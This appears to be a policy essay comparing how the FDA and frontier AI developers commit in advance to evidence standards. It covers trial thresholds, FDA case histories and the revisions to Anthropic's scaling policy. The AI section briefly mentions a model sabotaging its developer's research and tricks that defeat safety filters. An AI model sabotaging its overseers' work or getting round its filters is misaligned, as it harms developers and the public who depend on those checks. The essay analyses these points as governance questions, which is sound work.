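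Recht treats the exact threshold as a convention and suggests that t might as well be 2. That seems too relaxed when sponsors respond to the threshold. Tetenov estimates that deterring worthless drugs takes a much stricter threshold for a best-seller than for an average drug, so t should differ between them.

### A rule its author would want to drop

Some rules are hard to keep even for a regulator with no sponsor to deal with. A regulator that chooses its rule by minimax regret may disagree with the rule once it has the data. Lim and Park use an example from earlier work by the econometrician Jörg Stoye to show how large the disagreement can be.

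A trial gives 1,000 patients the old treatment, and 550 recover. It gives 100 patients a new treatment, and 99 recover. Under the minimax-regret rule for this problem, each recovery on the new treatment and each failure on the old one is a vote for the new treatment, and every other result is a vote for the old one. The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes and the old one gets 1 + 550 = 551, so the rule keeps the old treatment, although the new one's recovery rate was 44 percentage points higher.

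The rule is designed for the worst case, in which the two treatments differ by only about 2.3 points. Lim and Park prove that every prior that justifies the rule puts all its weight on differences of that size. No data can shift such a prior towards 44 points, so only a regulator with very strange beliefs would be content to follow the rule here.

The example is artificial, since the rule assumes that a fair coin assigns the patients, and a fair coin would almost never produce groups of 1,000 and 100. But milder conflicts occur in real data. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, researchers told some men how many others supported women working outside the home, then offered to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who got the information signed up, against 1 of the 16 who didn't. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test,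 but the vote is 22 to 24 against, so the rule withholds the information. Lim and Park found two such conflicts at the 5 percent level and 16 more at the 10 percent level, though among many overlapping subgroups.

They conclude that the minimax rule isn't credible unless something outside the decision-maker enforces it. They propose instead that the decision-maker anticipate how it will judge the data and choose a rule it will still accept after seeing them. In one version, the decision-maker calculates a confidence interval from the data and minimizes the maximum regret within it. For a choice between two treatments, this means adopting the new one whenever its estimated effect is positive.

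That rule is consistent but would be a poor one for a regulator facing sponsors. A drug with no effect has a positive estimate half the time, so with Tetenov's figures, a company would expect to gain $282 million by testing one. Lim and Park's decision-maker takes the data as given, so this incentive to test ineffective drugs doesn't arise in their model.

### When a departure is an improvement

A Bayesian would say that keeping the old treatment in Stoye's example is a mistake. If every recovery rate was equally likely before the trial, the regulator should now expect about 98 recoveries per 100 patients on the new treatment and 55 on the old one. Binding the regulator to the minimax rule would mean about 43 fewer recoveries per 100 patients. The Bayesian is right in this case, and the regulator should drop the rule.

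The reply depends on the regulator having all the relevant data, including results for the outcomes on which the drug failed. Suppose a drug fails on its registered outcome and succeeds on another. If the sponsor picked that other outcome from many, the success is weak evidence, as the example with 20 outcomes shows, even though the case for flexibility may look similar. A regulator that updates as if the sponsor had planned the test misapplies Bayes' rule.

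The reply also holds only if the departure doesn't change what sponsors do. That condition fails in Henry and Ottaviani's case, because sponsors give up sooner if they expect the regulator to ask for more evidence than it promised.

A regulator can check for both problems by asking whether it would have written the exception into the rule beforehand, knowing that sponsors would read it. An exception for cases where applying the rule would plainly misinterpret the data, or for an unforeseen hazard, would usually pass this test. An exception for promising secondary outcomes would not, since sponsors would respond by measuring more of them. If an exception passes, the regulator should add it to the published rule. Recht counts the fact that people can change such rules among their advantages.

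The regulator can often ask for another trial with the surprising outcome registered as primary, rather than choose between following the rule and dropping it. To decide when this is worthwhile, Epanomeritakis and Viviano propose the *A-value*, the highest cost at which a planned follow-up study is still worth running. It is calculated from the estimate and its standard error, without a prior. They applied it to 42 studies of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up cost of $500,000, and found that only three needed another study.

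Their calculation assumes that the first estimate is unbiased, which isn't true when someone picked the outcome because it looked good. It also assumes that the decision-maker bears the cost of the follow-up. When the sponsor pays instead, a regulator that often asks for a second trial may discourage sponsors from running the first, as in the two-test example.

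## How far drug regulators bind themselves in practice

In the models, a regulator either can commit to a standard or can't. The FDA is somewhere in between, because it publishes standards before companies run their trials but keeps the legal power to depart from them.

### From false labels to "substantial evidence"

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, banned adulterated drugs and false labels. Companies didn't need permission to sell a drug, so the government had no approval standard to announce. In 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. They didn't have to show that the drug worked, and they could start selling it after 60 days unless the government objected.

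The 1938 law left the standard of evidence largely to the FDA's reviewers. One of them, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for more data on the sleeping pill thalidomide, and each new submission restarted the 60-day review period. The drug was still off the American market in 1961, when scientists linked it to severe birth defects, which affected an estimated 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey's requests are a good example of what Henry and Ottaviani call "no commitment", and in this case her discretion to keep asking prevented many more birth defects.

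The thalidomide case helped lead to the 1962 law, under which the FDA must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug has its claimed effect. The law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug works. It does not specify an error rate or a number of trials.

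The two-trial standard and the 5 percent significance level both came from custom. The law refers to "investigations" in the plural, and the FDA took this to mean that a company should generally run two trials. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended the 5 percent level in the 1920s as a convenient cutoff. Medical researchers were using it routinely by 1970, when the FDA began to require a quantitative comparison with a control group. The agency's 1998 guidance on statistics describes 5 percent as conventional and allows other levels. The FDA's commitment to this level therefore depends on habit and guidance, which its officials can change without asking Congress.

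### What two trials at 5 percent achieve

A worthless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial at the two-sided 5 percent level, so it passes two independent trials with probability 0.025², or one in 1,600, as in Bates and colleagues' placebo calculation. A single trial gives the same protection if its result is significant at the two-sided 0.125 percent level, and some FDA reviewers have asked for about that level when a company had only one trial.

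This protection depends on the company running only two trials. If it runs five and needs any two to succeed, a worthless drug has about a 0.6 percent chance of passing, nearly ten times as high. The rule also rejects some good drugs. If each trial has a power of 80 percent, a good drug succeeds in both only 64 percent of the time.

The FDA has sometimes held companies closely to these levels. Dendreon tested Provenge, a treatment for prostate cancer, with a significance level of 4.9 percent for slowing the disease. One trial just missed it, at 5.2 percent. Patients on the drug lived longer, but Dendreon hadn't named survival as the primary outcome, and in 2007 the FDA declined to approve the drug. Dendreon then ran a larger trial with survival as the primary outcome, which succeeded, and the FDA approved Provenge in 2010. Another company, Nuvelo, agreed in advance that a single trial of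 its clot-dissolving drug would have to be significant at 0.125 percent. The result was significant only at 2.2 percent, and Nuvelo gave up on approval.

A 1997 law allowed the FDA to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", and the agency has used this power widely. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing et al., 2014) found that 37 percent of approvals between 2005 and 2012, and over 80 percent of those for cancer drugs, depended on a single decisive trial.

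### A written agreement about the trial

The same 1997 law created the FDA's most explicit form of commitment, the Special Protocol Assessment. A company can ask the agency to agree in writing that a trial's design is adequate to support approval, but only before the trial starts. The agreement covers matters such as which patients to enrol, the dose, the outcome and the planned analysis. Under the procedure described in the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the agency aims to answer within 45 days.

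Once testing has begun, the law allows a change to the agreement in only two cases. The company can agree to it in writing, or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug can decide that a "substantial scientific issue" has come to light since the trial began and is crucial for judging whether the drug is safe and effective. The FDA's examples include new safety concerns, data that cast doubt on the agreed outcome, and a shift in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease. The agency also counts a "reevaluation" of existing knowledge, so it can withdraw from the agreement without new data. It must give the company written reasons and a meeting, and the company can appeal.

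These procedures resemble the narrow, checkable exception that would discourage sponsors least, but the agency itself judges whether the exception applies. An agreement also commits the FDA to less than a promised approval standard would. The FDA agrees that the trial addresses the right question with a suitable design, but it may still find the results, or the application as a whole, unconvincing.

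The FDA reports that its drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1 percent of them. That share understates the risk to a company whose trial succeeds, because many trials fail and give the agency no reason to withdraw. If half the trials failed, the rate among successful ones could be close to 2 percent. That is still far below the 26 percent risk that the sponsor in the two-test example would tolerate. But these rates leave out cases where the FDA kept to the agreement and rejected the drug anyway.

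### Amarin, 2013

The best-known rescission concerned Vascepa, a purified fish oil made by Amarin. The FDA had agreed to a trial in patients who took statins and still had high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin had to show that Vascepa lowered triglycerides, and to have a much larger trial on heart attacks and strokes well under way before it applied.

In 2011 Amarin reported that the first trial had succeeded, with the higher dose lowering triglycerides by about 21 percent compared with placebo. Meanwhile, large trials of other drugs had found that lowering triglycerides in patients on statins didn't prevent heart attacks. In October 2013 an advisory committee voted 9 to 2 against approval for these patients, and the FDA rescinded the agreement within two weeks.

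The FDA had a respectable scientific reason, which outsiders could check because it came from published trials of other drugs. Its timing is harder to defend, because some of those results were available by 2011 and Amarin spent two more years enrolling patients under the agreement.

Amarin continued the larger trial anyway. In 2018 it reported that Vascepa had reduced major cardiovascular events by 25 percent, and the FDA approved the wider use in 2019. This did not show that the original standard was right, because the benefit seemed to depend little on how far triglycerides fell, and in 2022 another drug that lowered triglycerides failed to prevent heart attacks.

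This sequence of events resembles the temptation that a regulator faces in Henry and Ottaviani's model. The FDA offered a standard that was easier to meet, the company paid for the research, and the FDA then held out for stronger evidence. It got that evidence because the company was too far into the research to abandon it. The public probably gained in the case of this one drug. In the model, the harm comes from trials that other companies never start because they trust such agreements less.

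FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that every rescission of a special protocol assessment reduces the value of the procedure, especially when it comes near the end of a trial. A House committee asked the FDA to justify such changes more fully, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Special Protocol Rescissions Get U.S. Capitol, Venture Capital Attention*.

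### Eteplirsen, 2016

Three years later the FDA departed from its reviewers' standard in the other direction. Sarepta's eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys gradually lose muscle function because they lack the protein dystrophin. Sarepta applied under *accelerated approval*, which lets the FDA approve a drug based on its effect on a *surrogate*, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. No published rule specified how much dystrophin would be enough.

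Sarepta's main trial compared the walking of twelve boys with that of untreated boys from outside the trial. Separate data showed that dystrophin had risen from about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the normal level. In April 2016 more than 1,000 patients and supporters came to the advisory committee's meeting, and 52 members of the public spoke. The committee voted against approval, and the FDA's review team agreed.

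Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. She acknowledged serious deficiencies in how Sarepta had developed the drug, but judged that the evidence met the legal standard for accelerated approval. The director of the review team appealed, warning that the decision would encourage "public activism and intimidation as a substitute for data". The commissioner let her decision stand, and the FDA approved eteplirsen that September.

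Sarepta priced eteplirsen at about $300,000 per patient per year, and the company's shares rose by 74 percent. European regulators refused the drug in 2018. By 2021, the FDA had approved three more drugs of the same type based on dystrophin levels. Companies may have developed them anyway, since work on such drugs was already under way, but the eteplirsen decision showed them what kind of evidence could win approval.

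### Covid-19 vaccines, 2020

In June 2020, before the large American trials of Covid-19 vaccines began, the FDA published a numerical standard for all of them. A vaccine should reduce cases by at least 50 percent, and the lower end of the confidence interval should be above 30 percent. The second condition keeps a small trial from passing by luck. If a vaccine exactly halved cases, a trial with equal groups would need about 160 cases in total to meet this condition.

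The first two Covid-19 vaccines easily met the FDA's efficacy standard. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had 8 cases among vaccinated people and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95 percent with a lower limit of about 90 percent. Moderna's vaccine had an efficacy of 94 percent. In October 2020, the FDA also asked for a median of two months' follow-up after vaccination, and it kept to this despite objections from the White House. It authorized both vaccines for emergency use that December.

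These results did not test the commitment, because no plausible regulator would have rejected either vaccine. A vaccine with 45 percent efficacy at the height of the pandemic would have tested it. The closest case was in Europe, where the German company CureVac reported 48 percent efficacy in 2021 and later withdrew its application. The standard may still have been useful before the results arrived, since every company knew what it had to achieve, and a president who wanted a vaccine before an election could not easily have lowered it without anyone noticing.

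### Aducanumab, 2021

Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, in two large trials with the same design. The primary outcome was a clinical scale of memory and daily functioning. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis, following a rule fixed in advance, predicted failure. With more data, one trial showed that the high dose had slowed decline by 22 percent, while the other showed no benefit.

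In November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether the successful trial of aducanumab could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. None of the eleven members voted yes. During the meeting, FDA staff said that they were not using the drug's effect on amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in patients' brains, as a surrogate for benefit. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug using its effect on amyloid as a surrogate for benefit.

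Three committee members resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants an accelerated approval.

Changing the basis for approval after the trials is a clearer departure than the eteplirsen decision, because the FDA had said what it would not rely on. At least one sponsor seems to have reacted. Less than three weeks after the decision, Eli Lilly announced that it would seek accelerated approval for its own anti-amyloid antibody, using a mid-stage trial. The FDA turned that application down in 2023, so sponsors could not count on the leniency any more than on the earlier standard.

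### One trial as the default

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would normally ask for one adequate trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of the customary two trials. Confirmatory evidence could include results from similar drugs or laboratory work on how the drug acts. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad headed its centre for vaccines and gene therapies.

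They argue that a second trial adds little because companies now understand their drugs' biology much better and rarely test inert substances. They accept that, among inert substances, a second trial cuts false positives from 250 to 6 in 10,000. They put the cost of one such trial at $30 million to $150 million.

The incentives change considerably. The table follows the reasoning in Bates and colleagues' calculation for a placebo, on the assumption that a company starts the second trial only if the first succeeds.

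| | One trial | Two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worthless drug passes | 2.5% | 0.0625% |
| Chance that a good drug passes (80% power per trial) | 80% | 64% |
| Profit at which testing a worthless drug breaks even, at $30 million per trial | $1.2 billion | $49 billion |
| The same, at $150 million per trial | $6 billion | $246 billion |

These figures leave out the confirmatory evidence. That evidence would have to screen out about 39 of every 40 worthless drugs that pass the first trial to deter them as well as a second trial does. Evidence from animals and laboratory measurements seems unlikely to be that reliable, because many drugs with a plausible mechanism fail in large trials.

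Prasad and Makary may be right that companies test few inert substances today, but Tetenov's argument suggests that this is partly because of the old standard, so companies may test more of them now that the standard is looser. But the new policy should also lead to the approval of some good drugs that would have failed one of two trials, and some that companies wouldn't otherwise have tested.

The change is smaller than it sounds because single-trial approvals were already common. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the most common number of studies behind a new drug had been one since 2017. His database covers all the studies linked to a drug, so this is only a rough guide to how many trials were decisive.

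The policy is also less definite than a commitment. Prasad and Makary reserve the right to require a second trial if a drug's mechanism is unclear, if the trial measures a short-term or surrogate outcome, or if it has "some underlying limitation or deficiency". Almost any trial has a limitation, and reviewers may notice it only when the results arrive. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that companies want to know when the agency will use this discretion. Former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

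Both men had left the agency by September, but the policy has so far remained in place. In June 2026 the FDA issued revised draft guidance on when one trial and confirmatory evidence are enough to establish effectiveness (Mondaq, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, 2026). Once final, it will replace guidance from 1998.

### Disputes over what the FDA had agreed to

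In 2025 and 2026 an unusual number of companies complained that the FDA had changed its requirements after they had run their trials. In some cases the agency later reversed itself. In line with the agency's early advice, uniQure had tested a gene therapy for Huntington's disease by comparing treated patients with data from patients outside the trial. Under Makary and Prasad, the FDA demanded a new trial in which some patients would have sham surgery. Their successors decided the existing data were enough for a review, and uniQure applied in September 2026, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*.

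In February 2026, the FDA refused to review a Moderna flu vaccine because of its trial design, although it had signed off on the protocol. BioSpace's *Disc's Regulatory Comeback Plan for Rejected Drug Relies on Old FDA Leadership* describes the refusal. The following week, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency had agreed to review the vaccine.

The FDA twice rejected a melanoma treatment that Replimune had tested without a control group, and the two disagree about what the agency had told the company beforehand. The agency wrote that its advice had been consistent since March 2021. Replimune's chief executive said that reviewers hadn't raised the agency's objections during the mid- and late-cycle reviews, and that the company and the agency had agreed on the design of a further trial. Both accounts appear in BioSpace's *Replimune’s advanced melanoma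 drug rebuffed by FDA for second time*, and both could be true if the agency warned the company early and then stopped repeating the warning.

Biohaven made a similar complaint. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* reports that Biohaven and the FDA discussed using data from ordinary medical care in 2024, and that the agency cited problems inherent in such data when it rejected Biohaven's drug a year later. A company planning a trial may treat such a discussion as an agreement, although it isn't one.

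Capricor and the FDA disagreed about which version of a trial's statistical plan counted. The agency judged the company's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy by version 1.1, which was in place when the trial started. Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, said that 1.1 was an unsigned internal draft and that the company had relied on version 3.0, the latest it had submitted. The FDA rejected the therapy for a second time in late 2026, citing unauthorized changes to the plan, violations of blinding and unreliable data. Marbán replied that an audit the company commissioned had found no manipulation, according to BioSpace's *Capricor CEO says FDA never gave DMD cell therapy a ‘fair shake’*. The two could have avoided the dispute over versions by signing and dating a single plan before the trial, though this would not have settled the dispute over data quality.

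The FDA also rejected drugs for reasons it had given well in advance. It warned Summit Therapeutics in 2023 and again in 2025 that a lung cancer trial with mostly Chinese patients might not support approval in the United States. When Summit applied anyway, the agency refused, noting that 93 percent of the events behind the main result had occurred in patients enrolled in China, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection letter reveals FDA’s deeper concerns about trial design, safety*. BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design* reports that the FDA had also told Summit it would need a statistically significant survival benefit, which the trial didn't show. Summit may have hoped that the agency would relent, which was not unreasonable after the approvals of eteplirsen and aducanumab.

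It is hard to say how often the companies are right. They have a reason to tell investors that the FDA changed its standards, and the FDA has a reason to say it was consistent. The FDA published its rejection letters to Replimune and Summit, which helps, but the minutes of earlier meetings usually stay confidential.

### How much the standard varies

A regulator can apply different standards to different drugs without breaking a commitment. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argue in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that the standard should depend on the disease. For 25 of the most lethal diseases, they use data on death and disability to calculate the significance level that minimizes the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual benchmark is 2.5 percent in a one-sided test. They calculate a level of between 23.9 and 27.8 percent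 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

A deadly disease calls for a looser significance level because missing a good drug does so much harm. Suppose a trial has 90 percent power at the 2.5 percent level. Loosening the level to 25 percent raises the power to 99.5 percent. If half of the drugs tested are good, the change is worthwhile when missing a good drug does at least 2.4 times as much harm as approving a bad one. Alternatively, the trial could keep its 90 percent power at the looser level with only 36 percent as many patients.

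Isakov and colleagues assume that the standard of evidence doesn't affect which drugs companies test, and Bates and colleagues object to such proposals for that reason. At a significance level of 27.8 percent and a trial cost of $50 million, testing a worthless drug would be profitable on average if approval were worth more than $180 million. Isakov and colleagues' calculation is better treated as a guide to which diseases deserve more leniency than as a set of levels to adopt.

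In practice, the FDA varies its standard of evidence less systematically. Morant, Jagalski and Vestergaard (2019), in *Characteristics of Single Pivotal Trials Supporting Regulatory Approvals of Novel Non-orphan, Non-oncology Drugs*, found approvals in the European Union and the United States that depended on one decisive trial, even after excluding cancer and rare diseases, where a second trial is often impractical. Janiaud, Irony and colleagues (2021), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Reasoning in Approval Decisions When Efficacy Evidence Is Borderline*, studied drugs that the FDA had first turned down over weak evidence of benefit and later approved. They found that it did not apply its "substantial evidence" standard consistently. A company with a borderline result would therefore have had trouble predicting the FDA's decision from earlier ones.

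### How binding the promises are

The FDA's promises bind it most when they are written, specific and about the design of a trial. It has rescinded very few of its special protocol agreements, and it held Dendreon to the outcome named in advance. Informal advice and general standards such as "substantial evidence" bind it much less. The FDA has departed from its commitments in both directions. It demanded more evidence from Amarin and uniQure, as Henry and Ottaviani's model predicts, but approved drugs from Sarepta and Biogen on less evidence than reviewers or advisers wanted. A model in which the regulator is tempted in only one direction can't explain both kinds of departure.

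The record also weakens McClellan's argument that an agency handling many drugs will keep its word to protect its reputation. The officials who make the agency's decisions may have left by the time sponsors stop trusting it. By early 2026 nearly all the FDA leaders of 2024 had gone, and investment analysts were asking whether the new ones would honour a trial protocol that the company Disc Medicine had worked out with their predecessors, as BioSpace reported. At a meeting in late October 2026, the FDA's latest leaders promised predictable reviews for rare diseases, and several participants called for a framework that would outlast the current administration, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

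Nobody appears to have measured whether broken promises reduce later research, which is the effect that matters most in the theory. The closest evidence is on medical devices. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of a new type spent 34 percent longer in review than later ones, and that reviews became shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines. This suggests that clear standards save time, but it doesn't show what happens when the agency abandons them. A fall in share price shows what one company lost, not whether later research declined. *FDA Rejects Corcept and Outlook Filings, Crushing Stock Prices* (BioSpace, 2026) reports that Corcept's shares fell by 50 percent when the FDA asked for more evidence on a drug that had succeeded in one of two trials.

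A direct study would compare the number of trials companies start in a disease area before and after the FDA reverses itself there, using areas where it kept its word as a comparison. There have been at most about ten rescissions in two decades, too few for such a study. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 add more cases, but they overlap with the move to a single trial, which should by itself encourage companies to start more research.

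## What AI developers and governments fix before a model is tested

In the United States and Europe, no public agency has to approve an advanced AI model before its developer releases it. Developers decide which test results should make them withhold a model or protect it better, and most leading developers have published policies, called *safety frameworks*, on how they will decide. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first framework that September.

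In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined later. They agreed to name thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

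### Five things a developer can fix

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help people with little training to make a known biological weapon. Before testing the model, it could fix five things:

- The *capability threshold* is the level of ability that calls for safeguards. The company might set it at doubling a novice's chance of success.
- The *test* is the way it measures that ability, such as a trial in which 50 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help and 50 attempt them without it.
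- The *passing score* is the result at which it treats the model as below the threshold.
- The *tolerated error* is the chance it accepts that a model above the threshold will pass anyway.
- The *consequence* is what it does if the model fails, for example delaying the release until it has filters that block dangerous requests.

The FDA's standard for Covid-19 vaccines came close to fixing all five, including the tolerated error, through its condition on the confidence interval.

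The tolerated error is easy to forget. Suppose the company treats its model as safe unless the trial finds a significant difference at the 5 percent level. If the model doubles novices' success rate, from 10 to 20 percent, a trial of this size will miss the effect about 70 percent of the time. The 5 percent level limits false alarms about harmless models, but it doesn't limit false approvals of dangerous ones, the error that matters most here.

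### What four companies fix

The table compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
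|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | In words, with numbers for AI research | In words, with a number for AI self-improvement | In words | Mostly replaced by limits on test scores |
| Test | Left open | Left open | Left open | Named for some risks |
| Passing score | None | None | None | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; dishonest less than half the time on one benchmark |
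| Tolerated error | None | None | None | None |
| Consequence | Planned safeguards and published reports; delay only under stated conditions about rivals | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | An internal body must approve a safety case before broad release | Model must meet the limits before release |

The thresholds stated in words depend on qualifiers. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's High level for the same danger is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Google DeepMind's corresponding level, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes from the previous version of the company's framework, is help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Two careful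 people could look at the same trial and disagree about whether a rise from 10 to 15 percent counted as significant help.

Some of the wording does leave less room for judgment. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so the comparison doesn't shift as AI tools improve. Anthropic uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. It also describes such a weapon as having effects at least comparable to those of Covid-19.

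The clearest numerical thresholds are for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's models meet its threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

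xAI fixes the most in advance, but a fixed score is only as good as the test behind it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* doesn't list xAI among the seven companies that undertake to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A limit that allows a model to be dishonest in almost half of the cases on a benchmark is also very loose. A vague threshold applied by a cautious company might protect the public better than this one.

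Other critics complain, conversely, that some frameworks are too vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and finds it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide. Google DeepMind has added "tracked" capability levels to its critical ones in some domains, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes making explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Some of that judgment comes from the internal body that approves safety cases, which ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* describes.

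### How Anthropic stopped fixing its tests

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was closer to a trial protocol than the current one is. It called for evaluations every three months and specified how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities. It also required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times as much effective computing power reached the threshold.

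After a year, in October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the effect on safety minimal.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy replaced tests specified in advance with a case, made for each model, that the model was far enough from the threshold. The policy also doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It now says it can't give highly specific details in advance about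 which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Fixing AI tests in advance is difficult because a test for last year's model may be useless for this year's, whereas a drug trial measures an outcome such as survival that will mean the same thing in five years. But under Anthropic's old arrangement, outsiders could see that an evaluation was three days late, while now they can't easily see whether an argument that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold is weaker than it would have been a year earlier. Anthropic could have kept a milder form of that arrangement by publishing the planned tests for each model shortly before running them and explaining any later change.

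### The insiders of May 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each of its *AI Safety Levels* before building models that needed the level below it. These levels were groups of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third level, ASL-3.

Until 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to guard against theft by all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That day, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On 22 May it released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold for weapons assistance, but the company could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

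Anthropic made the change because it thought the danger from biological weapons came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. For automated research, it argued, the danger was that the model itself would sabotage the company's work, which security against theft does little to prevent.

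Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, objected that the new wording could exclude a large share of the technical staff, and that a company shouldn't lower a requirement just before it has to meet it. His second objection is stronger. Anthropic's argument about insiders may well be correct, but it didn't depend on anything discovered that month, so Anthropic could have made it a year earlier. Because the change came eight days before the release, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake or making the requirement easier to meet.

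Anthropic kept the main promise by applying costly safeguards when its evidence was only suggestive, but it changed the details of what those safeguards had to achieve.

### The end of the pledge to pause

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces this commitment to the first version, in which Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to need safeguards the company didn't have.

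On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It also said that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment had become more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that dropped the unconditional pledge. The new version separated what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

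Anthropic justified this by arguing that if one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but wanted to prepare for it.

Two conditional promises to delay remain in an appendix. Both concern *highly capable* models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument.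 It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The second promise is weaker than it looks because it depends on all relevant competitors meeting the condition. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80 percent chance of meeting it, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is only 33 percent, and a single failure releases Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic would also need to know a good deal about its competitors' private safety work. It writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this only describes its attitude, and no one could hold it to that.

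Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the dropped commitment among his reasons to doubt what the company stands for. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, including aggressive filtering of biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. Thezvi accepts that many of these choices were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them. Amodei's reply largely fails to answer Calvin's point, because past good conduct is a reason to trust a company's judgment but does not replace a promise that would hold if that judgment changed.

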